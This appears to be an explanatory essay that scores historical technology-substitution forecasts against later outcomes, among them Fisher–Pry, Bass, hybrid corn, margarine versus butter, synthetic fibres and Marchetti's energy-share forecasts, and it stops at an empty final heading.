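# How reliable past predictions of technology substitution have been

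## What a substitution forecast claims and how it is scored

Technology substitution is the replacement of one way of meeting a need by another, as when electric lamps replaced gas light. A substitution forecast claims that a new technology will take a stated share of some use from an old one by a given date. Firms use such forecasts to decide which factories to build, and governments use them to plan power stations and telephone networks. Since about 1970, many forecasters have used mathematical models of diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. Forecasters now make similar predictions about how soon artificial intelligence will displace search engines or some kinds of professional work. Enough of the older forecasts have reached their target dates to be compared with what happened.

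A substitution forecast usually combines three claims. The first is which technology will gain use and which will lose it. The second is the ceiling, the share of use at which the new technology will stop growing, which may be anything from a small part to the whole. The third is when the new technology will reach a given share, such as half. A phrase like "X will replace Y" doesn't separate these claims, but any of them can be right while the others are wrong.

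### One seed, several outcomes

Hybrid corn, grown from seed produced by a controlled cross between corn lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, but its use spread unevenly across the United States. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted growth curves by state and district and described the differences between areas by when adoption started, how fast it grew and the share of acreage at which it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives the figures. Hybrids covered 10% of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois in 1936, but reached that level in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. By 1959 they covered close to 100% of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, the main corn region of the Midwest, but had levelled off at about 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas.

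A forecaster in 1936 who took Iowa as the pattern for the whole country would have been right about the direction of change in both western Kansas and Alabama. For western Kansas, the ceiling would have been badly wrong. For Alabama, the date would have been more than ten years too early and the ceiling somewhat too high, since Griliches expected the South to settle at 70 to 80%. An optimistic forecaster in 1918, when the breeding method behind commercial hybrids first appeared, might have predicted that hybrids would occupy nearly all of Iowa's corn land within a decade. The ceiling would have been correct but the date too early, because substantial commercial use began only in the early 1930s.

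A forecast can also be wrong about which technology is being replaced, even when its numbers are right. Suppose a planner predicts that a new express bus will take a third of a city's commuters from the railway by a certain year. The buses may carry a third of commuters by then, but draw most of them from private cars. A railway that had closed lines because of the forecast would have made an expensive mistake.

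Griliches also explained why ceilings differ. On dry western land with low and variable yields, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated fields, so many farmers had no reason to switch. He added that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change the ceiling. A forecast ceiling therefore depends on conditions that can change after the forecaster has published.

### What the claim counts

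The 1918 forecaster made the common mistake of dating adoption from invention. Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, put the time from invention to complete commercialisation at no less than 20 years, and at half a century or more for many innovations. Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, cites a study in which successful energy technologies took 15 to 70 years from prototype to impact, with a median of 35. Electric lighting took about 70 years from invention to have any real effect, and then most of another century to displace gas.

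These figures come from technologies that succeeded. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Dvorak keyboard, devised in 1932 as an alternative to the usual typing layout, has never spread. A forecaster guided only by past successes will expect every new technology to succeed. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on sales forecasting by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, calls this a success bias and acknowledges that little is known about the sales patterns of products that failed.

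A forecast also has to specify which quantity it predicts. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) separates each technology's market share from the market's total output, because shares tend to change smoothly while total output reacts to many outside events. A technology's share can fall while its output rises. If a market doubles in size while the old technology's share falls from 100% to 60%, its makers sell 20% more. A forecast of the old technology's decline would then be right about its share but wrong about the number of factories it needed.

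Even "share" can mean several things. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the proportion of farmers who had used hybrids was higher than the proportion of corn land planted with them. A forecast that half of farmers will adopt hybrids can therefore come true years before a forecast that hybrids will cover half the acreage.

### The curves behind the forecasts

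Most diffusion models go back to the logistic curve, a symmetric S that starts out nearly exponential and flattens at the ceiling. One way to derive it treats a technology like an infection. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, list the assumptions: the number of possible users is fixed, any two of them meet equally often, each meeting between a user and a non-user has the same chance of passing the technology on, and nobody ever gives it up. New adoptions in any short period are then proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. With f for the fraction that has adopted and k for the speed,

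df/dt = k f (1 − f)

and the solution is f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where t0 is the date at which f reaches one half. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. It is fastest at the halfway point and slows again as non-users run out. The ceiling sits inside the first assumption, the fixed number of possible users. The modeller supplies it, and nothing in the equation produces it.

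Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied the curve to competition between an old and a new technology. Let f be the newcomer's share, so that 1 − f is the share of the old one. Then

ln[f/(1 − f)] = k(t − t0)

In words, the ratio of new to old grows by the same percentage every year, and on a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line. Fisher and Pry measured speed by the takeover time, the time the newcomer takes to go from 10% to 90%. At 10% the ratio of new to old is 1 to 9 and at 90% it is 9 to 1, so it has to grow 81-fold. Hence

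takeover time = ln 81 / k, or about 4.39/k

Fisher and Pry fitted 17 substitutions, including margarine for butter and synthetic for natural fibres. Their table, which Peterka reprints, gives takeover times of 10.5 years for basic oxygen furnaces replacing open-hearth furnaces in steelmaking and 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber.

Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) remark in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, a study of fuels from an international research institute in Austria, that two data points are enough to fix the model's curve. This simplicity limits what the model can forecast. Fisher and Pry postulated that a substitution, once it has gone as far as a few percent, will continue to completion. The model therefore cannot predict whether a newcomer will get through those first few percent, and it has a built-in ceiling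 of 100%.

Peterka gave the postulate an economic basis. If every technology has to pay for its own expansion out of its own earnings, then in the simplest case k equals the gap in production cost between old and new, divided by the capital needed for each extra unit of output. While the gap lasts, the cheaper technology keeps gaining, all the way to 100%. That is reasonable where the gap is about the same for every user. It was not the same for the farmers of Iowa and western Kansas. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka describe a variant by Blackman for such cases, which puts an upper limit C where Fisher and Pry had 1:

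ln[f/(C − f)] = k(t − t0)

Here t0 is the date at which the newcomer reaches half of its own ceiling.

Marketing researchers more often use the Bass model. Frank Bass, in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. In the form that Langrené and colleagues give,

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

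where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The term 1 − F is the fraction still to come, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. The number p is the part of that rate which does not depend on other users: people who try the product on their own initiative or because of advertising. The number q is the strength of imitation, that is, how much the rate rises as more people have the product and talk about it.

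Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. At launch, the remaining customers adopt at a rate of 10% a year. Once half have adopted, the rate for the rest is about 30% a year. Sales peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q), here about 2.8 years after launch. When p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, with q in place of k. When q is smaller than p, the curve has no S shape, and sales are highest on release and fall from then on, as with blockbuster films. In every version, F ends at 100% of the eventual adopters. The number of eventual adopters is a separate quantity, the market potential, which is again the ceiling.

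### Two points, two ceilings

The forecast depends heavily on that number. Suppose a newcomer has 2% of a market in year 0 and 5% in year 3. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of new to old rises 2.58-fold, from 2/98 to 5/95, so k is about 0.316. The newcomer reaches 50% at about year 12.3, and its takeover time is just under 14 years.

If the ceiling is 30% instead, the ratio of the newcomer's share to the rest of the 30% rises from 2/28 to 5/25, a 2.8-fold increase. That makes k about 0.343, less than 10% higher than before. Both curves pass exactly through the two known points.

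| Year | Share with a 100% ceiling | Share with a 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| 9 | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| 12.3 | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 29.6% |

At year 6 the two futures are 1.2 percentage points apart. A sample survey with a margin of error of two points could not separate them, and market statistics often have larger errors. By year 9 the gap is clear, but by then the newcomer with the low ceiling has passed half its ceiling, and whoever had to build a factory has probably built it. Early data give a decent estimate of speed, because speed is the slope of the line, but they hardly constrain the ceiling. When Wagenvoort simulated the problem, the ceilings estimated from early data were usually too low.

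Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to set the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of long-term buying intentions, and to use sales data only to estimate p and q. This seems sensible, although people are not very good at saying what they will buy in ten years. The ceiling is then at least an explicit assumption that others can challenge.

### Forecasts, hindcasts and scenarios

Because early data are compatible with such different ceilings, a curve that closely fits a complete history is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since the person who drew it knew where the growth stopped. A hindcast is a harder test, in which the modeller fits the curve only to early data and compares its continuation with later data that are already known. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka did this for energy and steel and called it "retroprognosis". A genuine forecast is a harder test still, since nobody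 can know the outcome when it is made.

The 1978 study of fuels by Marchetti and colleagues contains a hindcast, a forecast and a scenario. For the hindcast, they fitted curves to world energy shares from 1900 to 1920 alone and checked them against the following half century. They also extended the curves for coal, oil and gas into the future, which amounts to a forecast, although they described it as exploratory. The scenario, which they called "completely hypothetical", added a new source, solar or fusion power, that starts in 2000 and grows as fast as nuclear power. Wagenvoort, following the United Nations climate panel, defines a scenario as a consistent story about how things may unfold, with no probability attached, and a forecast as a distribution of outcomes derived from data. It makes little sense to mark a scenario wrong because events went another way, unless someone has presented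 it as a forecast.

Hindcasts also deserve some suspicion, because even an honest modeller tends to keep the set-up that works. Marchetti and colleagues chose the 20-year window, the type of curve and the published examples in the 1970s, when the later data were already available. Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions mixes past dates with forecasts without marking which is which. It gives 1907 as the halfway date for open-hearth steel replacing Bessemer steel, long before they wrote, and 1981 for plastics replacing metal in cars, ten years after.

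### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast fairly starts with recording what the forecaster claimed, when, and from what data. The claim should be recorded in the forecaster's own terms, including the use and place it covers and whether its figure is a share or a quantity. The data matter because a forecast based on a 2% share and three years of sales is much bolder than one based on a 40% share and twenty years. Comparing the claim with the outcome then gives an error for each part of the claim.

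- **Direction.** The forecast is right if the named newcomer gained share from the named rival.
- **Ceiling.** The error is the forecast ceiling minus the level at which the share settled, in percentage points. If the share is still moving, the error stays open, unless the newcomer has already passed the forecast ceiling.
- **Timing.** The error is the number of years between the forecast date and the actual date for the same level of share. If the newcomer never gets to that level, the entry is "not reached".

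A forecaster who saw the 2% and 5% in the example might assume a ceiling of 100% when the market's ceiling is 30%. The forecast has the right direction, but its ceiling is 70 points too high. Its timing error depends on the level. The technology reaches 10% after 5.7 years, very close to the forecast of 5.4, but it reaches 20% after 9.7 years instead of 7.9 and never reaches 50%. Someone who checked the forecast only at year 6 would have judged it accurate, so a score should give the date of the check and the level it used.

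The same entries work for both margarine and electric cars, though some will stay blank. Someone who says only that one thing "will replace" another has forecast a direction, and it would be unfair to invent a ceiling or a date for them. But the plain Fisher–Pry curve levels off at 100%, so a forecaster who draws it has forecast that ceiling even without stating the figure.

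## Margarine for butter, synthetic fibres for cotton

Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions is now old enough to compare with what happened. Two of its entries, margarine for butter and synthetic for natural fibres, are easy to check because the US Department of Agriculture has published figures on both for decades.

Fisher and Pry, who worked at General Electric's research centre in Schenectady, New York, fitted their line to each of the 17 cases, then rescaled the time axes to lay all the cases over one another. The points fell close to a single line, and Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted "remarkably well". But rescaling makes any two logistic curves identical, so the overlay shows only that each history had been roughly logistic so far.

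The forecast comes from their assumption that a substitution will run to completion once it has reached a few percent. In the table that Peterka reprints, margarine reaches half of its combined market with butter in 1957, with a takeover time of 56 years. Synthetic fibres reach half in 1969, with a takeover time of 58 years. A logistic curve is symmetric, so the newcomer reaches 90% half a takeover time after the halfway date, which is 1985 for margarine and 1998 for synthetic fibres.

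### Margarine

In 1942 the supply available per American, which the department uses as a stand-in for consumption, was 16.4 pounds of butter and 2.9 pounds of margarine. By 1972, according to Bentley (2016), in *After surpassing butter in the 1950s, Americans' per capita consumption of margarine*, butter had fallen to 5.0 pounds and margarine had risen to 11.1. Wartime butter rationing had accustomed people to the taste of margarine, and after the war governments relaxed restrictions on it, including bans on colouring it yellow. Bentley and Ash (2016), in *Butter and Margarine Availability Over the Last Century*, add that farmers were growing more soybeans to feed livestock, which made soybean oil, margarine's main ingredient, plentiful and cheap. Margarine passed butter in 1958, one year after the halfway date in Fisher and Pry's table.

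*Margarine Consumption and Prices* (Gazelle and Velde, 1974) lists consumption in pounds per person for selected years. The last column below gives the share on a logistic curve with Fisher and Pry's halfway date and takeover time.

| Year | Margarine (lb) | Butter (lb) | Margarine's share | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 36% | 37% |
| 1955 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 48% | 46% |
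| 1960 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1965 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 61% | 65% |
| 1970 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 67% | 73% |
| 1973 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 70% | 78% |

The curve is within two points of the record up to 1960. After that, margarine kept gaining, but more slowly than the curve, and by 1973 it was about eight points behind. A forecaster who refitted the curve then would probably have lengthened the takeover time and kept the ceiling at 100%. In June 1974, Gazelle and Velde correctly described margarine use as "still expanding".

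Margarine use peaked two years later, at 12.0 pounds a person. It fell slowly in the late 1970s and faster from 1994, and by 2005 Americans were eating less margarine than butter. According to the curve, margarine should have had 98% of the combined market by then. Margarine was down to 3.5 pounds by 2010. Butter was at 5.5 pounds in 2013 and reached 6.8 pounds in 2024, according to Dairy Foods in *Butter consumption reaches all-time high* (2025). That record is for a series that starts in 1975, and Americans ate more than twice as much butter per person in 1942.

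Under the scoring rule, the predicted direction was right for about five years after the 1971 paper, until margarine peaked, and wrong after that. The halfway date was accurate, but it had already passed when Fisher and Pry wrote, and the 90% date is scored "not reached". The predicted ceiling was nearly 30 percentage points too high even when margarine was near its peak.

Health advice at first favoured margarine but later counted against it. Sellers promoted it as the healthier spread because it contained less saturated fat than butter, and Gazelle and Velde thought the "cholesterol scare" had influenced many buyers. But the partial hydrogenation that manufacturers used to make vegetable oil spreadable also produces trans fats, which researchers later linked to heart disease. Scrinis (2014), in *Nutritionism. Hydrogenation. Butter, margarine, and the trans-fats fiasco*, blames the long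 dispute over butter and margarine for drawing attention away from the hydrogenation process. Bentley and Ash say only that butter "may owe" part of its recovery to worries about trans fats and to newer suggestions that saturated fat is less harmful than people once thought.

Price doesn't explain the reversal. Butter cost about 3.1 times as much as margarine in 1946, 2.4 times as much in 1973 and 3.7 times as much in 2005, so margarine lost its lead while its price advantage was widening. This counts against Peterka's economic argument, in which the cheaper product keeps gaining for as long as the cost gap lasts. It is also unclear how strongly the two products compete on price. Gazelle and Velde found that margarine's retail price rose by about 2 cents when butter's rose by 10 cents, as expected of substitutes, but they had only 14 years of data. A later review, Rethink Priorities' *Inconsistent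 evidence for price substitution between butter and margarine*, found widely varying estimates.

Butter replaced less margarine than the market shares suggest. Its use per person rose only from 5.0 pounds in 1972 to 5.5 in 2013, while margarine lost about 70% of its peak volume. By 2016 the two spreads together had fallen to roughly half their level of 25 years earlier, because cooks and food companies had turned to liquid oils. A forecast of margarine's share against butter leaves out these oils, which took most of the trade.

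### Cotton

*Synthetic Substitutes in Agricultural Markets* (USDA Economic Research Service, 1967) reports that synthetic fibres such as nylon and polyester grew from under 3% of the American fibre market in 1949 to about a third in 1965. In 1953 synthetics cost 92 cents a pound, adjusted for the greater amount of cloth a pound of them yields, against about 32 cents for cotton. By 1965 their price had fallen to 53 cents, still above cotton's. Synthetics gained market share while they were more expensive, the opposite of what later happened with margarine.

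Cotton's share of US fibre demand fell from 60% in 1962 to about 30% in 1982, according to the USDA Economic Research Service (1999). Wool's share was tiny, so synthetics had roughly 70% in 1982, compared with the 73% predicted by Fisher and Pry's curve. An error of a few points after eleven years is good forecasting, and anyone checking the curve in 1982 would have had good reason to trust it.

Cotton's share then recovered to 35% by the late 1980s and 40% in 1997. The curve's forecast for synthetics that year was 89%, at least 29 points too high, since cotton's share left them at most 60%. Cotton use rose by about 20 pounds a person in those fifteen years, to more than 32 pounds.

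Americans gave up most of their margarine but not their polyester. Their total fibre use doubled from about 39 pounds a person in 1962 to more than 80 in 1997, and their use of fibres other than cotton roughly tripled. Synthetics lost share after 1982 because cotton use grew faster, so a polyester maker who had planned factories from the share forecast might still have run them at full capacity.

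The research service attributed the recovery to a shift in taste towards natural fibres and to cheap imported clothing, which trade agreements made easier to buy. Relative prices also mattered, and the service estimated that a 10% rise in the price of cotton relative to polyester lowers cotton use by American mills by about 5%. Because so much cotton was imported as finished clothing, consumers used more cotton per person in 1997 than in the early 1960s, while American mills used slightly less. The accuracy of a forecast that cotton would lose ground could therefore depend on whether it was judged by mill use or consumer use.

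Worldwide, by contrast with the United States, synthetic fibres overtook cotton in consumption and kept gaining. They now make up roughly two-thirds of world fibre production, and cotton about a fifth. The 1971 forecast has been right about the direction of change worldwide, but the synthetic share is well below the 98% its curve would have reached by now. The share is still changing, so its ceiling is not yet known.

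### What the department expected

The agriculture department also made forecasts in this period. In *Synthetics and Substitutes for Agricultural Products*, Gallimore (1972) reported that margarine had more than two-thirds of the market for table spreads and that synthetics or blends made up nearly half of all broadwoven cloth. He projected at least two levels of market penetration in 1980 for each of several products, including cotton, wool, leather, dairy products and sweeteners. He expected that farming would remain the major supplier of the country's food and fibre, and that synthetics would cause it no major adjustment problems during the 1970s.

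The numerical part gives two levels, so it is closer to a pair of scenarios than to a forecast, and there is no single predicted ceiling to check for accuracy. Ward and King also made their fibre projections for 1980 conditional, in another department bulletin.

Gallimore's general claims were right about food. Even the margarine that displaced butter was made mostly from soybeans, so dairy farmers lost and soybean farmers gained. For fibre alone, the claim was already out of date, since cotton supplied only about a third of American fibre use in 1972. Its share fell only a few more percentage points over the next ten years, which fits his view that the worst was over. But cotton use per person fell from about 20 pounds to about 12, which growers may well have considered a major adjustment, though 1982 was a recession year.

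In 1974 department economists extended the trends again, this time with figures that can be checked. They first tried to explain cotton use by prices and incomes, and when those equations failed, they used a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric relative of the logistic, to describe cotton's decline at the mills. They expected Americans to use 82 to 90 pounds of fibre each in 1985, including 14 to 18 pounds of cotton, and warned that fuel and petrochemical shortages could slow the growth of synthetics. Those figures imply a cotton share of 17 to 20%, but the share stopped falling at about 30%, and total fibre use did not pass 82 pounds per person until about 1998.

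A longer-term department projection, which a National Academies volume reproduces, showed cotton acreage falling from 13.0 million acres in 1972 to 10.4 million in 1985 and 10.1 million in 2000. The 1985 figure was close, but American farmers harvested about 13 million acres in 2000, as many as in 1972.

### Why share alone cannot reverse

Margarine's share fell, which the logistic equation does not allow. In the equation, the newcomer's share f grows at the rate k f (1 − f). If k is positive, this rate is positive at every share between 0 and 100%, so growth can slow but the share can never fall. The only inputs are the share and a constant, so the equation cannot account for the effect of a medical finding or a trade agreement.

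Letting k change over time would describe the history well enough, but a forecaster in 1974 would have needed to know when k would change sign and by how much. To bring margarine from 70% in 1973 to 50% in 2005, k would have to average about −0.027 a year instead of Fisher and Pry's +0.078.

The theorists were partly aware of the problem. In Peterka's version of the model, the extra amount that consumers will pay for a better product counts as a reduction in its cost. Marchetti and colleagues conceded in 1978 that this amount is not always stable, and that advertising or "official propaganda" can shift it. Dietary advice is a clear example. For such cases, the 1978 paper recommended studying consumers and the spread of information in more detail, which amounts to adding variables.

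The research service's 1999 study added variables. Its equation for cotton use by American mills includes total fibre demand, the relative prices of cotton and polyester, the trade balance in cotton textiles, and a term for trade liberalisation. The equation accounts for about 93% of the variation from 1962 to 1997 and follows the turn in the early 1980s. For 1998, which was not in the data used to fit it, the equation estimated 19.5 pounds per person. The actual figure was just above 19.3.

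But that test used the actual total demand and trade balance for 1998. A forecaster in 1980 would have had to predict the trade agreements and the change in taste for the equation to be useful. The equation explains cotton's recovery better than a growth curve does, but it probably would not have predicted the recovery.

### The substitutions that went through

A defender of Fisher and Pry can reply that margarine and synthetic fibres are exceptions and that most of the 17 substitutions went to completion. The replacement of soap by detergents is a good example. *Time* reported trade association figures in which American soap output fell over five years from 3.7 to 2.3 billion pounds while detergent output rose from 0.4 to 1.8 billion, so detergents gained the same 1.4 billion pounds that soap lost.

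Even here the curve fits less well near its end. Fisher and Pry gave detergents a halfway date of 1951 and a takeover time of 8.75 years, which implies a market share of more than 99% by 1965. The research service's 1967 article puts farm-based materials at 96.3% of the soap and detergent market in 1945 and still at 19.3% in 1965. It counted raw materials rather than finished products, which may explain some of the gap. Bar soap surely explains some of it too, since detergents replaced soap much more thoroughly in the laundry than in the bathroom.

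Steel also changed in the direction the model implies, but more slowly. For the replacement of open-hearth furnaces by basic oxygen furnaces, which blow pure oxygen through molten iron, the table lists a halfway date of 1968 and a takeover time of 10.5 years. The curve passes 99% by 1980, when open hearths were still making more than a tenth of American steel. The last open hearths closed in the early 1990s. By then, electric furnaces that melt scrap were taking market share from both, and they now make around 70% of American steel.

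Fisher and Pry's list is also a selection, and it is hard to know how many other substitutions got past a few percent and then stalled. The 1967 article gives a small check, because it describes six markets in which synthetics had passed that mark by 1965. Soap and fibres are two of them. The other four did not go to completion:

- **Industrial alcohol.** The share that producers made from grain and other farm materials fell from 61% in 1946 to 16% in 1965. Corn later came back on a vast scale as a source of fuel ethanol, with government support.
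- **Glycerin.** Synthetic glycerin rose from about 10% of production in 1945 to 57% in 1965. Biodiesel plants, which yield natural glycerin as a by-product, later flooded the market, and synthetic producers closed.
- **Sweeteners.** Saccharin and cyclamates had about 6% of the market in 1965, measured by sweetness. The US government banned cyclamates in 1969 after tests on rats suggested a cancer risk.
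- **Protein feed.** Urea, a cheap chemical source of nitrogen, rose from 8.7% of the market in 1955 to 12.2% in 1964. Only ruminants such as cattle and sheep can use it, and only in limited amounts.

These six are not a random sample either, because the article chose them to illustrate the advance of synthetics, which should have favoured the postulate. A forecaster did not need hindsight to see that urea's share would be limited, because the article noted the technical limit on how much of it farmers can put in feed. A Fisher–Pry line through the two urea figures would still have run to 100%.

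## Coal, oil, gas and nuclear power

Fisher and Pry's model has two competitors, but the world has usually relied on three or four important energy sources at once. If each source follows its own logistic curve, the shares will generally not add up to 100%. In the 1970s, Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic addressed this problem with a rule for the leftover share. Much of what their model forecast resulted from that rule.

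### The source that takes what is left

In the model of Marchetti and colleagues, each source goes through growth, saturation and decline. A newcomer grows along a logistic curve as if it had no rivals. A source already in decline keeps losing share along a falling logistic curve, whatever the newcomers do. Only one source saturates at a time, the oldest one that is still gaining share, and during this phase it has no curve of its own. It gets what the others leave. If f_j is the share of the saturating source, then

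f_j(t) = 1 − (the sum of all the other shares)

Suppose wood has 5% of the market and coal 30%, both falling, while gas has 15% and is rising. Oil has the remaining 50%. Ten years later the curves might put wood at 3%, coal at 20% and gas at 24%, which leaves 53% for oil. After another ten years they might put them at 2%, 13% and 36%, which leaves 49%. The peak in oil's share comes entirely from subtracting the other three shares from 100%.

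The modeller also has to decide when oil's decline becomes logistic and gas takes over as the residual source. Marchetti and colleagues tracked y = ln[f_j/(1 − f_j)], where f_j is oil's market share. This Fisher–Pry curve bends near the peak and straightens as the share falls. They ended the saturation phase when y″/y′, the ratio of curvature to slope, reached its minimum, and had y follow a straight line from then on. They based this criterion on past substitutions rather than a theory of fuel markets.

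These rules strongly shape the results. When Marchetti and colleagues raised the nuclear share they assumed for 2000 from 6% to 10%, coal's path stayed the same, oil's hardly changed, and gas lost most of the share that nuclear power gained. They called the insensitivity of declining fuels "very refreshing, if unexpected", but it followed almost inevitably from their assumption that new energy sources do not affect declining ones.

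### Fifty years from twenty

The main evidence that the method could forecast was the hindcast from 1900–1920 data. Its curves stayed close to actual market shares for the next half century, except for gas, which had only about 2% of the market in 1920 and was off by about 7 percentage points after fifty years. Marchetti (1992), in *Nuclear Energy and Its Future*, concluded that forecasts fifty years ahead might be accurate to "a few percent".

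The forecast for gas was off by seven points, more than a third of its actual share, since gas supplied less than a fifth of world energy in 1970. Marchetti and colleagues pointed out, fairly, that the period included a depression and a world war. But no major new source arrived in that time, since nuclear power was still negligible in 1970. The hindcast was therefore a good test of whether shares recover from temporary shocks, but a poor test of what happens when the speed of substitution changes.

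### The score at the end of the century

*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared Marchetti's 1970s forecast with the shares at the end of the 20th century. The last column adds approximate shares for 2024.

| Source | Forecast | Outcome, about 2000 | Error in points | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | −12 | about a third |
| Gas | 52% | 25% | +27 | about a quarter |
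| Coal | 10% | 25% | −15 | just over a quarter |

The forecast correctly predicted that oil and coal would lose share between 1973 and 2000 and that gas would gain. Its levels were badly wrong, and no source has reached its forecast level since, so all three dates score "not reached". In 1973 oil had just under half of the world's commercial energy, coal a little over a quarter and gas under a fifth. Assuming that these shares would stay the same would have produced errors of roughly 11 percentage points for oil, 7 for gas and 2 for coal, much smaller than the model's.

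The model overstated gas by exactly as much as it understated oil and coal combined, because it treated gas as the residual source once oil had begun to decline. Its forecast that gas would supply half of the world's energy therefore depended on oil and coal declining on schedule.

Some national forecasts were worse. The curves for West Germany showed oil almost disappearing by 2000, and Marchetti and colleagues wondered whether cars would then run on hydrogen or methanol. In 2000, oil still supplied nearly 40% of reunified Germany's energy.

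Their figure for nuclear power in 2000 was accurate, but they had assumed it rather than derived it from the model. Nuclear power's share in the late 1970s was too small to determine the slope of its curve, so they chose 6% for 2000, deliberately below what the official construction plans implied. The actual share was between 6% and 7%. Extending the logistic curve from 1% in the early 1970s through 6% in 2000 gives nearly a quarter by 2025, but the actual share is now about 5%.

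### Why the shares stopped moving

The shares of the main energy sources hardly changed for about two decades from the mid-1980s. Before that, the oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979 had made oil so expensive that power companies replaced it, largely with coal and nuclear power. Marchetti and colleagues had not expected the first shock to matter much. They argued in 1979 that similar price changes in the past had not affected the rates of substitution, presumably because the prices of rival fuels soon caught up.

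High prices also led people to use less energy. The world's economic output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000, and America's by about 60%. A review of American forecasts, summarised by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 had failed to foresee this response. Slower growth in demand probably slowed substitution too. A new fuel gains share mainly when companies build new plant, and a company with enough power stations has little reason to scrap one that works.

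Meanwhile, gas and nuclear power, which might have displaced coal, both ran into trouble. Marchetti blamed the flat share of gas on laws that stopped power stations from burning it. Reactor orders collapsed as costs rose, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 hardened opposition to nuclear power. China, which had a lot of coal and little gas, then industrialised using coal. Its coal use nearly tripled between 2000 and 2013, and coal's share of world energy rose to about 30%, the highest in four decades.

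The good fit over a century did not indicate that this would happen, partly because it was weaker evidence than it seemed. Marchetti and colleagues counted about 300 cases, but they drew them from 60 sets of data, mostly about the same fuels in the same industrial countries. The world data include only two complete substitutions, of coal for wood and of oil for coal. A hundred annual points along a smooth line determine its slope precisely, but they provide much less evidence about whether the slope can change.

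The theory also made it easy to explain away the first data that contradicted it. Marchetti and colleagues held that the system absorbs every disturbance "elastically", as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Modis (2024) dates the first deviations to the mid-1960s in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*. He recalls that supporters of the method dismissed them for years as temporary, and that researchers at IIASA kept the model unchanged as late as 2002. In 1992, although Marchetti could see that coal and gas had been flat since about 1975, he forecast that gas would surge during the 1990s and coal use would fall drastically. Gas gained only a point or two of share in that decade, and world coal use ended it slightly higher.

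### Efficiency as a competitor

The energy historian Vaclav Smil concluded in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think that nothing could influence the energy system. According to Devezas and colleagues, Smil argued that many forces began to reshape energy use after 1973, and that the shares of different energy sources became largely stable rather than continuing to shift. He pointed to the return of coal, the decline of nuclear power, the end of Japan's boom, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's unexpected gains in efficiency. He doubted that logistic models suited long-term forecasting because they cannot account for such changes.

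Marchetti and Smil agree that energy transitions are slow, but they disagree about whether prices and politics can change a transition once it has started. Marchetti's curves gave a new source about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, insists that transitions take many decades and mocks forecasts of quick ones.

Devezas and colleagues accepted that the shares had frozen but argued that Marchetti had left out a competitor, energy efficiency. They combined oil and gas into a single source and credited efficiency with the energy it saved. If F is a fossil fuel's actual share and E is economic output per unit of energy, relative to a starting year, the fuel's adjusted share is F/E and efficiency receives the rest, F(1 − 1/E). For example, if a fuel has 45% and E has risen to 1.5, the fuel keeps 30% and efficiency gets 15%. After this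 adjustment, fossil fuels decline again, efficiency rises, and the logistic pattern seems to resume.

It is hard to see how this repair could have failed on past data. If F stays constant, which is the anomaly that needs explaining, the adjusted share still falls whenever E rises. Efficiency then "gains share" in any period when the economy grows faster than energy use, whatever happens among the fuels. Devezas and colleagues also had to make choices such as the starting year, which fuels to combine, and how long to keep counting an old saving. Some of the data behind their curves were projections, because they took the US Energy Information Administration's forecast of almost constant fuel shares up to 2020, added an efficiency gain of 2% a year, and found that the result looked logistic.

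A testable version would settle those choices in advance and give dates. We can check the 2% rate against later data, and the world has improved slightly more slowly. In projections up to 2075, Devezas and colleagues also had a new source, "nuclear/renewables", growing at the historical rate. They will have been wrong if no new source grows that way, but they did not specify which source, so growth in any alternative to fossil fuels would count in their favour.

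The repair also makes the forecast much less useful. Someone planning a coal mine needs to know how much coal people will burn, but the adjusted shares are fractions of a total that differs from actual consumption.

Modis rejected the efficiency adjustment because it depends on unreliable monetary figures. He instead combined coal with oil, since both are heavy polluters, and again obtained nearly straight lines from 1965 onwards. Only three pairs of fossil fuels are possible, and in both revisions the pair was chosen after the old pattern had failed. Modis at least gave dated figures, forecasting from data up to 2020 that coal and oil together would supply 54% of world energy in 2025. In 2024 their share was still closer to 60%.

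### A falling share of a growing total

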